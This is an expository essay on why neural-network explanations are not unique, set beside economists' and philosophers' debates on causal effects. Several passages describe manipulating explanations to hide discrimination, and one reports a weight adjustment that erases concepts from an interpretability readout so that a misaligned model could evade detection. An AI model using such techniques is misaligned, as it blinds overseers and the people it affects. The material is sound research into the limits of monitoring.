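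But the weight on gender is still 0.9. Gender can change without income or taxes changing, so the model's behaviour determines the partial derivative with respect to gender. The bank has hidden the discrimination from someone who compares the sizes of the scores, but the gender score by itself still reveals it.

For images, Anders and colleagues trained a second network to match the original's outputs while giving explanations in the shape of the number 42. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs (the MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 datasets). The similarity between the manipulated explanations and the target was around 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. One manipulated network distorted the explanations from gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and the effect carried over to test images.

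They propose projecting the explanation onto the directions along which the data varies, which removes the part that the network's behaviour on the data doesn't determine. For the digits and clothing, they estimated these directions by fitting a flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours. The photographs were too sparse for this, so they trained an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four processors. After projection, the original and manipulated networks had similar explanations. When they trained networks specifically to manipulate the projected explanations, the manipulation was much less successful.

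Projection gives a unique answer, but that answer is still not the effect of one variable. In the three-unit example, projection turns the gradient of every network in the family into (0, −1, −1), the shortest of the possible gradients. The intrinsic estimator, one of the methods that Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman compared, selects one set of age, period and cohort effects in a similar way. The result of projection depends on the units of measurement. If the network stored ten times $a_3$ instead of $a_3$, with its weight reduced to match, the same projection would give $a_1$ a score of about +0.49 rather than zero.

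### Activations in trained networks

In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from inputs to the activations of language models. They examine the J-lens, a recent tool for finding which words an internal vector is making a model more likely to produce. The J-lens multiplies the vector by an average Jacobian from its layer to the last one, and converts the result into token scores. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, someone can change this readout arbitrarily without changing the model's outputs. They also trained a small adjustment to a model's weights that erased concepts from the readout but left the model's outputs unchanged, and a misaligned model could escape detection this way.

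Mackey and colleagues also tested the obvious remedy, a J-lens that keeps only the directions along the reachable set. It performed substantially worse than the alternatives because the projected derivatives largely cancelled in the middle and later layers. Anders and colleagues had found that projection made image explanations less noisy, and they regarded the part it removed as essentially random. The language model results are evidence that the removed part is not just noise. Mackey and colleagues think regularisation and the network's computational limits shape its response away from the reachable set, but they think it is hard to guarantee what information this response preserves.

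Training is one reason the free part is not completely arbitrary. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that gradient descent changes a layer's weights by multiples of the layer's input activations. The learned part of the weights therefore lies in the span of those activations, and only the random starting values contribute anything outside it.

In the three-unit example, all the activations lie on a plane through the origin, so training the output weights alone never changes the weights' component perpendicular to that plane. Output weights that start at zero end at (0, −1, −1). Weights that end at (2, 1, −3) must have started with the same perpendicular component, for instance at (2, 2, −2). The whole +2 for $a_1$ is then left over from the starting values. A penalty on large weights, which developers often use, would gradually shrink it. This reasoning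 is weaker when the reachable set is curved, because the points on a curve can span the whole space even though the curve has only one direction at each point.

An image classifier's gradients depend heavily on how it was trained. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) measured the angle between classifiers' loss gradients and the data surface, and found that the gradients often pointed away from the surface. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) proved that a model's input gradients lie approximately along the data surface if the model is more robust to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it. They confirmed this for three kinds of training that make models robust. Such training narrows the range of gradients a network is likely to have, but it doesn't prevent a developer from deliberately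 training for a misleading one.

### Credit for a feature that a model ignores

Researchers who use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, disagree over the same choice between keeping and breaking the dependence. Suppose we reveal a model's input features one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when we reveal that feature, averaged over all possible orders. Computing the expected output requires averaging over the features that are still hidden, using either the values compatible with the revealed features or all the values in the data, regardless of what has been revealed.

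Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple case where this matters. A model has two inputs that are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The model's output is $x_1$, and it ignores $x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Features revealed | Dependence kept | Dependence broken |
|---|---|---|
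| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the dependence is kept, revealing $x_2$ first raises the expected output by 1/2, because it shows that $x_1$ is 1. Revealing it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/4, the same as for $x_1$. If the dependence is broken, revealing $x_2$ never changes the expected output, so its Shapley value is 0 and that of $x_1$ is 1/2.

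Janzing and colleagues argue for breaking the dependence. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into a program. One can enter any combination of numbers, however closely the attributes are related, and those numbers cause the output. Measuring the effect of an input therefore means setting it without changing the distribution of the others, which is an intervention in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their simulations also favour this version, but they are weak evidence because every model is linear and the answer treated as correct is a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what breaking the dependence gives.

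Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend keeping the dependence between variables. Models that agree on all realistic data then get the same explanation, whereas breaking the dependence lets a developer hide the use of a sensitive attribute. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Sex had a Shapley value of zero in the retrained network when the dependence was broken, but the two networks had similar explanations when it was kept.

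They also object that breaking the dependence requires running the model on unrealistic inputs, where its output may be meaningless. In one test, a model detected outliers among data points with 20 features. The real outliers broke the usual pattern in their first five features, so those features should have received the five highest scores. With the dependence broken, the scores failed this test in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and two-thirds with the most noise. Mixing features from different data points had created new outliers.

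Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, hold that breaking the dependence between features is better for finding what would change a particular model's output, while keeping it is better for finding what produced the data. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features with the dependence broken. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They identified more of the 40 with scores that kept the dependence, because the fitted model often used only one gene from a correlated group.

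Newer methods for checking explanations can also involve choosing between these aims. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by whether a simple nearest-neighbour model predicts accurately from the features it ranks as important. This avoids unrealistic inputs, and the paper applies it to explanations that hide discrimination. But in the loan example, the method could not distinguish an explanation based on income from one based on taxes, because the two features predict equally well.

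*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a position between the two sides, using the causal relations among the features. If two features are related only through a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other's distribution, so the result is the same as if the dependence were broken. If one feature causes the other, setting the cause changes the other's distribution, but not the reverse. Applying this to a neural network would break the dependence between units in the same layer, which share the input as a common cause, but would let a change in an earlier layer affect later ones.

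### Two networks, two mechanisms

The main reply to the non-uniqueness argument is that the weights (2, 1, −3) and (0, −1, −1) are different mechanisms, which the gradient correctly distinguishes. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a network as a causal model in which each layer causes the next. If the inputs do not cause one another, the partial derivative for an input is the effect per unit of change of setting that input to a very slightly different value. The same holds for units in a single layer. Overwriting $a_1$ alone changes the first network's output but not the second's.

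The reply is to reject the premise that units must have the same causal role in networks that behave alike. This is reasonable, since two programs can reach the same answers by different steps. Networks also differ from social surveys in that someone with access to a network can read its weights directly, whereas a sociologist sees only outcomes and cannot tell which set of slopes produced them.

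In the loan example, the bank's altered classifier does multiply taxes by −1,000, so the gradient accurately describes the formula. But the size of that number doesn't measure how important taxes are to the decision, because the contribution from income almost exactly cancels the contribution from taxes for every applicant.

The gradient for $a_1$ thus describes how one particular network computes its output from its activations. This is useful to someone who plans to edit the network. When both inputs are 1, setting $a_1$ to zero lowers the output from −3 to −5 with the weights (2, 1, −3) and has no effect with (0, −1, −1). The gradient does not describe how the output changes when a different input raises $a_1$, because that change is the same in both networks while the gradients differ.

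## The economists' condition for reading a coefficient as a cause

Economists face the same difficulty with the equations they fit to data. Many equations can describe the same record of prices and quantities equally well, just as the weights (2, 1, −3) and (0, −1, −1) give the same outputs. But only some will still hold after a government changes a tax. Economists call an equation structural if one can use it to work out what would happen with different inputs and it stays the same when other parts of the system change.

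### Autonomy

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained this kind of stability with a car. Someone driving on a flat, dry road can measure the car's top speed at each position of the gas pedal and find an accurate relationship. That relationship is enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction, by contrast, describe parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the other parts. Using a term from his teacher, Ragnar Frisch, Haavelmo said that these laws have a high degree of autonomy and the pedal relationship has very little.

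An equation derived by combining several others depends on all of them, so it usually has less autonomy than each of them and never has more. Nobody can identify the original equations by mathematics alone, because infinitely many other systems can be derived from them. Haavelmo thought that finding the autonomous ones takes factual knowledge and intuition, and called it an art. Decades of stability do not prove that a relationship is autonomous, since it may have held only because nothing happened that would break it.

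Haavelmo also distinguished the free variation one equation allows from the variation a whole system allows. An economist who writes down a single equation considers what would follow if its inputs took certain values, without asking whether those values can occur together. The other equations in the system rule out most of the combinations. Similarly, the output equation of the three-unit example accepts any three activations, but the other equations confine them to a plane.

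Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits an earlier paper by Haavelmo, from 1943, with treating each structural equation as a hypothetical experiment. Take two variables that influence each other:

$$y = ax + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x = by + \varepsilon_2$$

$\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ stand for all other influences. The coefficient $a$ is the change in $y$ per unit of $x$ in an experiment where someone, such as a government, sets $x$. It generally differs from the slope of a regression of $y$ on $x$, because in ordinary data $x$ also responds to $y$. Pearl recounts that the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth were still arguing about this in 1992. Goldberger interpreted $ax$ as the expected value of $y$ if $x$ were fixed. Wermuth objected that it is not the expected value of $y$ among the cases observed to have that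 $x$. Both quoted Haavelmo, and Pearl thinks both were correct.

### Heckman's definition

Economists use the phrase *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal", for a change in one factor while the others stay fixed. Heckman turns this into a definition of cause. Let an output depend on $N$ inputs:

$$Y = F(X_1, \ldots, X_N)$$

The marginal causal effect of input $X_i$ is the partial derivative $\partial F / \partial X_i$, provided no functional relation connects the inputs. Heckman calls this assumption of independent variation "strong but essential". If a firm's constraints prevent one input from changing alone, one can still define an effect for each kind of joint change the constraints allow, but Heckman distinguishes these from the ceteris paribus effects that make up a causal law.

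One of Heckman's examples is production in fixed proportions. Suppose a workshop makes each bicycle from one frame and two wheels, so that $X_1$ frames and $X_2$ wheels make $Y = \min(X_1, X_2/2)$ bicycles. With 10 frames and 20 wheels, it makes 10 bicycles. An eleventh frame is necessary for an eleventh bicycle but not sufficient, so adding only the frame leaves output at 10. Removing a frame reduces output to 9. The slope in $X_1$ is therefore 0 going up and 1 going down, and the partial derivative with respect to $X_1$ does not exist at this point.

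The workshop can keep a spare frame, so its inputs are variation-free, even though changing only one may not affect output. If its supplier sold only kits of one frame and two wheels, and the workshop used every part it bought, the numbers of frames and wheels could not vary separately. One could then define the effect of adding a kit, but not of adding a frame alone.

Heckman's definition applies to a model and doesn't require anyone to have observed the change. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2008) distinguishes the domain of a function, which theory specifies, from the combinations of inputs that appear in data. If the inputs in a sample are functionally dependent, we can't determine their separate effects from that sample, even if we can imagine varying each input alone.

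How to interpret the +2 for $a_1$ depends on this choice of domain. If a researcher's theory allows the three activations to take any values, +2 is the causal effect of $a_1$ by Heckman's definition, although running the network on more inputs could never measure it. If the theory confines the activations to the plane, $a_1$ has no ceteris paribus effect. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have ceteris paribus effects of −1 and −2 in either case, because each can change without the other.

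The rest of the model also matters. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman and Pinto (2023) compare four models that share the equation $Y = \beta T + U$, where $T$ might be a treatment and $U$ stands for unobserved causes. When $T$ and $U$ are unrelated, $\beta$ is the effect of $T$, and an ordinary regression estimates it correctly. When $T$ and $U$ share a cause, or when $U$ influences $T$, $\beta$ is still the effect of $T$, but the regression generally estimates it incorrectly. In the fourth model, $T$ influences $U$, so a change in $T$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $U$, and $\beta$ measures only the direct effect.

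### Causes that a market determines together

The difficulty that occupied economists for much of the twentieth century is that a market determines price and quantity together. Consider an invented market for lumber, with price $P$ and quantity $Q$:

$$\text{Demand: } Q = 120 - 2P + D \qquad\qquad \text{Supply: } Q = P + S$$

$D$ stands for anything that makes buyers want more lumber at a given price, such as higher incomes. $S$ stands for anything that makes producers offer more, such as better sawmills. These are external variables, which the model takes as given. Price and quantity are internal variables, which its equations determine. Solving for them gives what economists call the reduced form, with only external variables on the right:

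$$P = 40 + \frac{D - S}{3}, \qquad Q = 40 + \frac{D + 2S}{3}$$

When $D$ and $S$ are both zero, the price is 40 and the quantity is 40. No other combination satisfies both equations, so the domain of price and quantity is a single point, and the price cannot change while everything else stays fixed. Heckman concludes that in equilibrium "there is no meaning attached" to a causal effect of a price change.

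Regressing quantity on price doesn't solve the problem. If only $S$ varies over the years, the data lie along the demand curve and the slope is −2. If only $D$ varies, they lie along the supply curve and the slope is +1. If both vary independently and equally widely, the slope is −0.5, which matches neither the buyers' response to price nor the producers'.

The solution is to use an external variable that affects one side of the market only. Better sawmills do not appear in the demand equation. If $S$ rises by 3, the price falls by 1 and the quantity rises by 2, and buyers have responded to nothing except the price. In general, since $S$ can affect demand only through the price, the chain rule gives

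$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial S} = \left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial P}\right)_{\text{demand}} \frac{\partial P}{\partial S}$$

Dividing by the last factor, which must not be zero, gives the slope of demand as a ratio of two reduced-form derivatives:

$$\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial P}\right)_{\text{demand}} = \frac{\partial Q/\partial S}{\partial P/\partial S} = \frac{2/3}{-1/3} = -2$$

Economists call this an exclusion, because $S$ is absent from the demand equation. $D$ is absent from the supply equation, so the same calculation with $D$ gives the slope of supply, $(1/3)/(1/3) = 1$. If several variables meet the condition for the same equation, they all give the same slope.

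The ratio can be badly wrong if the variable does belong in the demand equation. Suppose better sawmills also create jobs, so that each unit of $S$ raises demand by half a unit at any given price. The price then falls by 1/6 per unit of $S$ and the quantity rises by 5/6, which gives a ratio of −5 even though the slope of buyers' response to price is still −2.

Heckman and Vytlacil (2007), in *Econometric Evaluation of Social Programs, Part I*, use exclusion to define causal effects among internal variables, as well as to estimate them. Pearl (2007), in *More on Where Economic Modeling is Heading*, extends their definition to larger systems and sets it out in four steps:

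1. Choose an external variable that appears in the equation for the cause.
2. If it appears in any other equation, exclude it from that one, for example by putting a constant in its place.
3. Solve the resulting system, so that each internal variable depends only on external ones.
4. Divide the derivative of the effect with respect to the chosen variable by the derivative of the cause with respect to the same variable.

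In the three-unit example, the ratio of the change in the output to the change in $a_1$ depends on the second step. The input $x_1$ appears in the equations for both $a_1$ and $a_3$. If it stays in both, raising $x_1$ by one raises $a_1$ by one and lowers the output by one, so the ratio is −1. If the constant 1 replaces it in the equation for $a_3$, the output becomes $2x_1 + x_2 - 3(1 + x_2)$ and the ratio is +2. No external variable in the original network affects only $a_1$, so getting +2 requires changing the network's equations.

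According to Heckman, the causal effect of one internal variable on another is undefined within a model if the model's external variables cannot vary independently or if changing them also changes the equations.

### Replacing an equation

Pearl's own definition alters the equations from the start. To find the effect of a variable, one deletes the equation that determines it, puts a constant in its place and leaves all the other equations as they were. He calls this surgery. In symbols, let $M$ be the model, let $u$ be the values of its external variables, and let $M_x$ be the model after someone has replaced the equation for $X$ with $X = x$. The value that $Y$ would have had if $X$ had been $x$ is

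$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)$$

The right-hand side is the solution for $Y$ in the altered model. The effect of $X$ is how much this solution changes when $x$ changes.

Pearl traces the idea to a 1943 paper in which Haavelmo asked how much people would consume if a government adjusted its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. Haavelmo kept the equations for consumption and investment and added an adjustable term for government spending to the income equation. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold deleted the income equation instead.

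To compare surgery with exclusion, Pearl uses a system in which three variables influence one another:

$$Y_1 = aY_2 + cY_3 + U_1, \qquad Y_2 = bY_1 + X + U_2, \qquad Y_3 = dY_1 + U_3$$

The aim is to find the effect of $Y_2$ on $Y_1$. Let $a = 3$, $b = -\tfrac14$ and $c = d = \tfrac12$.

For the exclusion method, $X$ already appears only in the equation for $Y_2$, so nothing needs removing. Solving the system gives

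$$\frac{\partial Y_1}{\partial X} = \frac{a}{1 - ab - cd} = \frac{3}{1.5} = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial Y_2}{\partial X} = \frac{1 - cd}{1 - ab - cd} = \frac{0.75}{1.5} = 0.5$$

The ratio is 4. If $X$ rises by 1, $Y_1$ rises by 2, $Y_2$ by 0.5 and $Y_3$ by 1, and these changes satisfy all three equations.

For surgery, one deletes the middle equation and raises $Y_2$ by 1 directly. The change in $Y_1$ is then 3 plus half the change in $Y_3$, which is itself half the change in $Y_1$. So $\Delta Y_1 = 3 + \tfrac14 \Delta Y_1$, and again the answer is 4. In symbols, both methods give

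$$\frac{a}{1 - cd} = \frac{3}{1 - \tfrac14} = 4$$

The coefficient $a$ is 3, which is the effect of $Y_2$ on $Y_1$ with $Y_3$ held fixed. The rest of the effect comes from feedback through $Y_3$. Neither calculation depends on $b$, because $b$ describes how $Y_2$ responds to $Y_1$, and the question is how $Y_1$ responds to $Y_2$.

Pearl at first wrote that the two methods could disagree. After a reader, David Pattison, sent comments, he corrected the algebra and said that they probably always coincide, though he could not see an easy proof. For smooth systems there is a short one. If $X$ appears only in the equation for $Y_2$, the other equations are the same before and after surgery. Suppose that they determine the remaining variables once $Y_2$ is given. Then $Y_1$ depends on $X$ only through $Y_2$, and the chain rule gives

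$$\frac{\partial Y_1}{\partial X} = \left(\frac{\partial Y_1}{\partial Y_2}\right)_{\text{surgery}} \frac{\partial Y_2}{\partial X}$$

Dividing by the last factor, if it is not zero, shows that the ratio equals the result of surgery.

### The quarrel over definitions

The numbers agree, so the dispute is about which operation defines a causal effect. Heckman and Vytlacil hold that one need not shut down an equation, and that exclusion is the more basic idea. Pearl replies that removing a variable from an equation is a kind of surgery. Exclusion also requires an external variable in the equation for the cause, which many models lack. Pearl points out that one can always add a fictitious variable, but this brings the method close to his own. He also notes that a ratio of derivatives is hard to apply to variables that change in jumps.

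Pearl's main argument concerns a manufacturer whose prices have followed costs for years and who is now thinking of doubling the price. Say the price has always been 1.5 times the cost, and the cost is 10, so the price is 15. If the cost rose to 20, the price would rise to 30, but the manufacturer wants to know what happens at a price of 30 when the cost is still 10. Deciding to double the price ends the rule that linked price to cost. Pearl concludes that one has to remove the rule from the model, and that no external variable can substitute for removing it.

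Adding a surcharge of 15 to the usual price also gives 30, but the price still follows the cost, so if the cost later rises to 12, the price becomes 33, whereas under surgery it stays at 30. Haavelmo's version is between the two. It keeps the equation and adds a term, as a surcharge does, but the term keeps changing so that the variable stays constant, as it does under surgery.

This argument is convincing for decisions that replace a rule, and Heckman's framework can accommodate such decisions. He writes that if a government sets prices from outside the market, the partial derivatives of the demand and supply equations are causal effects. The disagreement is narrower than the polemics suggest, and concerns whether one may replace a rule this way in a model where nothing outside the system sets the price.

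Heckman worries that shutting down one equation might change the parameters of the others. Pearl first answers that this surgery is an operation on symbols, so its physical consequences do not matter to a definition. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, adds the example of two falling objects that both accelerate at the rate $g$. No one can change gravity for only one of them, so their equations share a parameter. Yet anyone can catch one object while the other continues to fall. Catching it adds a force that overrides its equation but does not change $g$.

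The example shows that a shared parameter need not prevent separate interventions, but it can't show that real interventions generally leave the other equations intact. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas blamed the failed predictions of large economic models on relationships that had shifted when policy changed. Pearl answers that anyone asking about such a policy must ask for the effect of the whole policy, including its side effects, and not just of the variable it targets. This is sound advice, but the economist still has to find out what those side effects are, which was Heckman's concern.

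### Which equation to remove

Heckman and Vytlacil raise another problem, which is that a system of simultaneous equations may have no single equation that determines a given variable. In the lumber market, for example, both equations relate quantity to price, and there is no reason to treat one rather than the other as the equation for the price.

Clarke (2021), in *Causal Contributions in Economics*, works out what surgery implies for such a market. In the lumber example, suppose that one sets the price at 39 instead of 40, with $D$ and $S$ at zero:

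| Equation removed | Equation kept | Quantity at a price of 39 | Effect per unit of price | Real arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Demand | 42 | −2 | The government takes over production and supplies all that buyers want |
| Demand | Supply | 39 | +1 | The government is the only buyer and takes all that producers offer |

A lower price thus raises the quantity in one case and reduces it in the other. Each result correctly answers a clear question, but "the effect of price on quantity" could refer to either.

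Pearl correctly replies that exclusion has the same ambiguity. The external variable $S$ gives −2 and $D$ gives +1, so one still has to choose. He adds that the problem disappears when each equation determines one particular variable, even if the variables feed back on one another. A neural network is simpler than a market in this respect, because its code computes each activation with one equation, and it is clear which equation to replace.

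Another objection remains whichever equation is chosen. Clarke points out that economists who ask about a lower lumber price usually have a competitive market in mind, but each row of the table describes a market where competition has ended on one side. He compares this to asking what would happen if a car's steering wheel turned 90 degrees to the right. People who ask that normally want to know what the car would do, not what would happen if someone took the wheel off and turned it by hand. Clarke and LeRoy have each proposed theories that keep the system working normally.

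### Parts without a cause of their own

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes a more general objection to surgery. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) describes a system as modular, roughly, when each effect in it has a cause of its own that affects nothing else in the system. An experimenter could then use that cause to change one variable separately. Cartwright argues that most systems lack modularity, though many writers on causation treat it as a feature of all causal systems.

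Cartwright's main example is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes the rack open and also breaks the electrical circuit. The lever moves the rack, but the rack has no separate cause of its own, because it is bolted to the lever. The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests that causes have helping factors, and one might count the bolt as the missing separate cause. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of what makes the device this kind of toaster, so it is a reason these causal laws hold and not one of the causes within them.

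Cartwright also imagines a sealed device whose parts work only in a vacuum, so nobody can break through the cover to change one part without affecting them all. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or its steps would not count as causation, even if they looked causal. Cartwright finds this odd. The example shows that causation doesn't depend on an outsider's ability to intervene, but it doesn't show how large each cause's effect is, which is what surgery is supposed to measure.

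Cartwright's *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007) uses the example of a carburettor. The shape of its chamber helps determine several causal relations, so an engineer who redesigns the chamber to alter one will alter the others too. Pearl answers that an engineer could install a regulator that fixes the flow of gas without changing the chamber. He also defends defining the effects of changes that nobody can make directly. No available law or campaign can simply stop people smoking, but scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and sometimes infer it from experiments they can carry out, such as restrictions on advertising.

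The regulator is a good answer for the carburettor, but adding it makes a different device. Someone planning to fit a regulator needs to know how that device would behave, but its behaviour may do little to explain why the original carburettor flooded.

Cartwright applies the same reasoning to what-if questions. Suppose one common cause completely determines two variables. If the first had been different, would the second have been different? It would if the common cause had changed, but not if someone had altered only the first variable. Pearl's method always gives the second answer. Cartwright accepts that this makes the question unambiguous, but any fixed rule would do that, and people sometimes want the other answer. The activations $a_1$ and $a_3$ are close to her example because, with $x_2$ fixed, both depend entirely on $x_1$.

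Cartwright also argues that experimenters can manage without modularity. A pill may help a patient through the drug in it and through the optimism that comes with any treatment. Researchers give a control group a dummy pill, which has a similar effect on mood, and the comparison cancels that effect out, so they don't need a way to deliver the drug without affecting mood. One could treat the three-unit example the same way. Raising $x_1$ by one changes the output by −1. If one knows that the route through $a_3$ contributes −3, subtracting it leaves +2 for the route through $a_1$. But the network's behaviour doesn't determine the −3, so one has to read it from the weights or change $a_3$ directly.

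### Two questions for any coefficient

To interpret a coefficient as a cause, one has to ask whether the change it describes can occur and whether the other relationships in the system would still hold if it did.

The coefficient of 0.443 in the wage regression describes a change that cannot occur. The driver of Haavelmo's car can press the pedal at any time, but the recorded relationship between pedal and speed will not hold if the engine is replaced. A government can set the price of lumber, but only by suspending either the supply equation or the demand equation, and the sign of the effect depends on which equation is suspended.

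Whether the coefficient of +2 on $a_1$ can be read as a cause depends on how $a_1$ is changed. No input can change $a_1$ alone, but a programmer can do so by overwriting it during a run. The output equation still holds in that case, because the code applies the same weights to whatever numbers it receives.

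## Effects that depend on how the change is produced

When a programmer overwrites an activation, the change comes from outside the network's own equations. LeRoy, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, would keep such changes out of causal analysis. He defines an intervention as a change in one or more external variables that leaves every equation as it is. The analyst solves the model with one set of values for the external variables, solves it again with some of those values changed, and compares the two solutions.

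LeRoy objects that surgery makes the model depend on the question. An economist asking about the effect of wages deletes one equation and an economist asking about the effect of prices deletes another, so they end up with different models of the same economy. He also regards the constants in an economic model as fixed, like π, so he thinks that changing one compares two models instead of finding an effect within one. In his view, an analyst who wants to vary a coefficient must treat it as an external variable. By this standard, replacing the weights (2, 1, −3) in the three-unit example with (0, −1, −1) compares two networks.

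### Neutral and conditional effects

Under this rule, an internal variable changes only because some external variable has changed, and several external variables may be able to change it. LeRoy (1995), in *Causal Orderings*, points out that changes in these external variables usually have different consequences for the rest of the system, so asking for the effect of one internal variable on another is "generally meaningless". The exceptions are effects that are the same however the change in the cause came about, which LeRoy (2015), in *Implementation-Neutral Causation*, calls implementation-neutral.

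*Reconsidering Causation* states this as a condition on paths. The effect of $y_1$ on $y_2$ is implementation-neutral if $y_1$ influences $y_2$ and every path to $y_2$ from the external variables that help determine $y_1$ passes through $y_1$. Anyone who knows the value of $y_1$ then learns nothing more about $y_2$ from knowing which external variable changed $y_1$.

LeRoy illustrates the failure of this condition with two equations:

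$$y_1 = \beta_{11}x_1 + \beta_{12}x_2, \qquad y_2 = \alpha_{21}y_1 + \beta_{22}x_2$$

The variable $x_2$ reaches $y_2$ through $y_1$ and also directly. To raise $y_1$ by one, an analyst can raise $x_1$ by $1/\beta_{11}$ or $x_2$ by $1/\beta_{12}$, and the results differ:

$$\Delta y_2 = \alpha_{21} \ \text{ (through } x_1\text{)}, \qquad \Delta y_2 = \alpha_{21} + \frac{\beta_{22}}{\beta_{12}} \ \text{ (through } x_2\text{)}$$

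He mentions a family choosing between an expensive private university and a cheaper public one. We can apply his equations to this case with invented numbers. Let $y_1$ be what the family spends on the degree, $x_1$ a scholarship, $x_2$ the family's income and $y_2$ the student's lifetime earnings, all in thousands of dollars. The family spends the whole scholarship and a fifth of its income on the degree. Each thousand spent adds 3 thousand to lifetime earnings, and each thousand of family income adds another 0.4 thousand by other means, such as useful contacts.

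If the scholarship grows by a thousand, spending rises by a thousand and earnings by 3 thousand. Family income must grow by 5 thousand to raise spending by the same amount, and earnings then rise by $3 + 5 \times 0.4 = 5$ thousand. A regression of earnings on spending would give a mixture of these two effects on earnings. If scholarships and incomes vary independently and account for equal shares of the variation in spending, the slope is 4.

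LeRoy calls $x_2$ a confounder and calls the effect of $y_1$ with $x_2$ held constant conditional causation. Its coefficient here is $\alpha_{21}$, or 3. The family needs this number because it already knows its income and wants to know what a more expensive degree would add. A historian who knows only that a student's family spent an extra thousand dollars cannot say how much that added to earnings without knowing where the money came from.

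Only external variables may be held constant in this way. The value of an internal variable follows from its external causes, so fixing it while they change would contradict one of the model's equations. Deleting the equation for $y_1$ and setting $y_1$ directly would also give 3 in this example, but LeRoy still considers the deletion an inadmissible change to the model. He does not object to the result of a deletion when the effect is implementation-neutral. The two approaches give different answers when every external cause of a variable is a confounder, because holding them all constant leaves nothing that could change the variable.

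### One more pupil

Clarke describes LeRoy's theory as a variant of Heckman's and develops a different one. He starts with the ceteris paribus idea and adds conditions until it stops giving wrong answers.

One condition, from Clarke, rules out holding fixed anything that the cause itself affects. In a bodybuilder example, each unit of gym activity directly adds 3 units of muscle and also leads the bodybuilder to eat 2 more units of protein, each of which adds 4 units of muscle. Holding protein fixed gives an effect of 3, but the overall effect of gym activity is $3 + 4 \times 2 = 11$. LeRoy's current theory also gives 11, since both routes to muscle pass through gym activity. In *Implementation-Neutral Causation*, he had ruled out neutral effects that combine a direct path with a separate indirect one.

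Clarke's main example is a child's attainment at school, $Y$. It depends on the number of other children in the class, $V$, on hours of extra-curricular activities, $W$, and on local education policy, $X_1$. Parental income, $X_2$, and the child's attitude to education, $X_3$, act through the other variables. With his illustrative constants, in which a larger class happens to help, the model is

$$V = 4X_1 + X_2, \qquad W = \tfrac12 X_2 + 2X_3, \qquad Y = \tfrac12 V + 2W + 5X_1$$

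For a child called Menno, the external variables are 10, 3 and 4. His class has 43 other children, he spends 9.5 hours on activities, and his attainment is 90.5. Surgery sets the number of other children to 42 and leaves everything else as it was, which gives an attainment of 90. One more pupil therefore adds 0.5 to his attainment.

Someone who relies on "other things being equal" can get any answer at all. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $Y = 7X_1 + 1.5X_2 + 4X_3$. Since $V - 4X_1 - X_2$ is zero for every child, adding any multiple $\lambda$ of it leaves the equation true:

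$$Y = \lambda V + (7 - 4\lambda)X_1 + (1.5 - \lambda)X_2 + 4X_3$$

With $\lambda = 100$, this becomes $Y = 100V - 393X_1 - 98.5X_2 + 4X_3$, which still gives 90.5 for Menno and the right answer for every other child. All the variables on the right are causes of attainment, and class size affects none of the others. Yet if its coefficient were read as an effect, one more pupil would add 100 units to attainment, or subtract 100 with $\lambda = -100$. The non-uniqueness argument for networks uses the same algebra to build different networks with the same behaviour, whereas here all the equations follow from one model.

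Clarke's remedy is to require that the change could happen while the system is "working normally", which means that all the model's equations hold. There must be a possible case in which the class size changes and the variables held fixed do not. The equation with $\lambda = 100$ fails, because policy and parental income together determine the class size. An equation of this form passes only if one of those two drops out, which happens at $\lambda = 1.75$ and at $\lambda = 1.5$. The model's original equation for $Y$ also passes, and gives 0.5:

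| Held fixed | How the class gains one pupil | Effect on attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Parental income and attitude | Policy rises by 0.25 | 0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| Policy and attitude | Parental income rises by 1, which also adds half an hour of activities | 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Policy and activities | Parental income rises by 1 and attitude falls by 0.25, so activities do not change | 0.5 |

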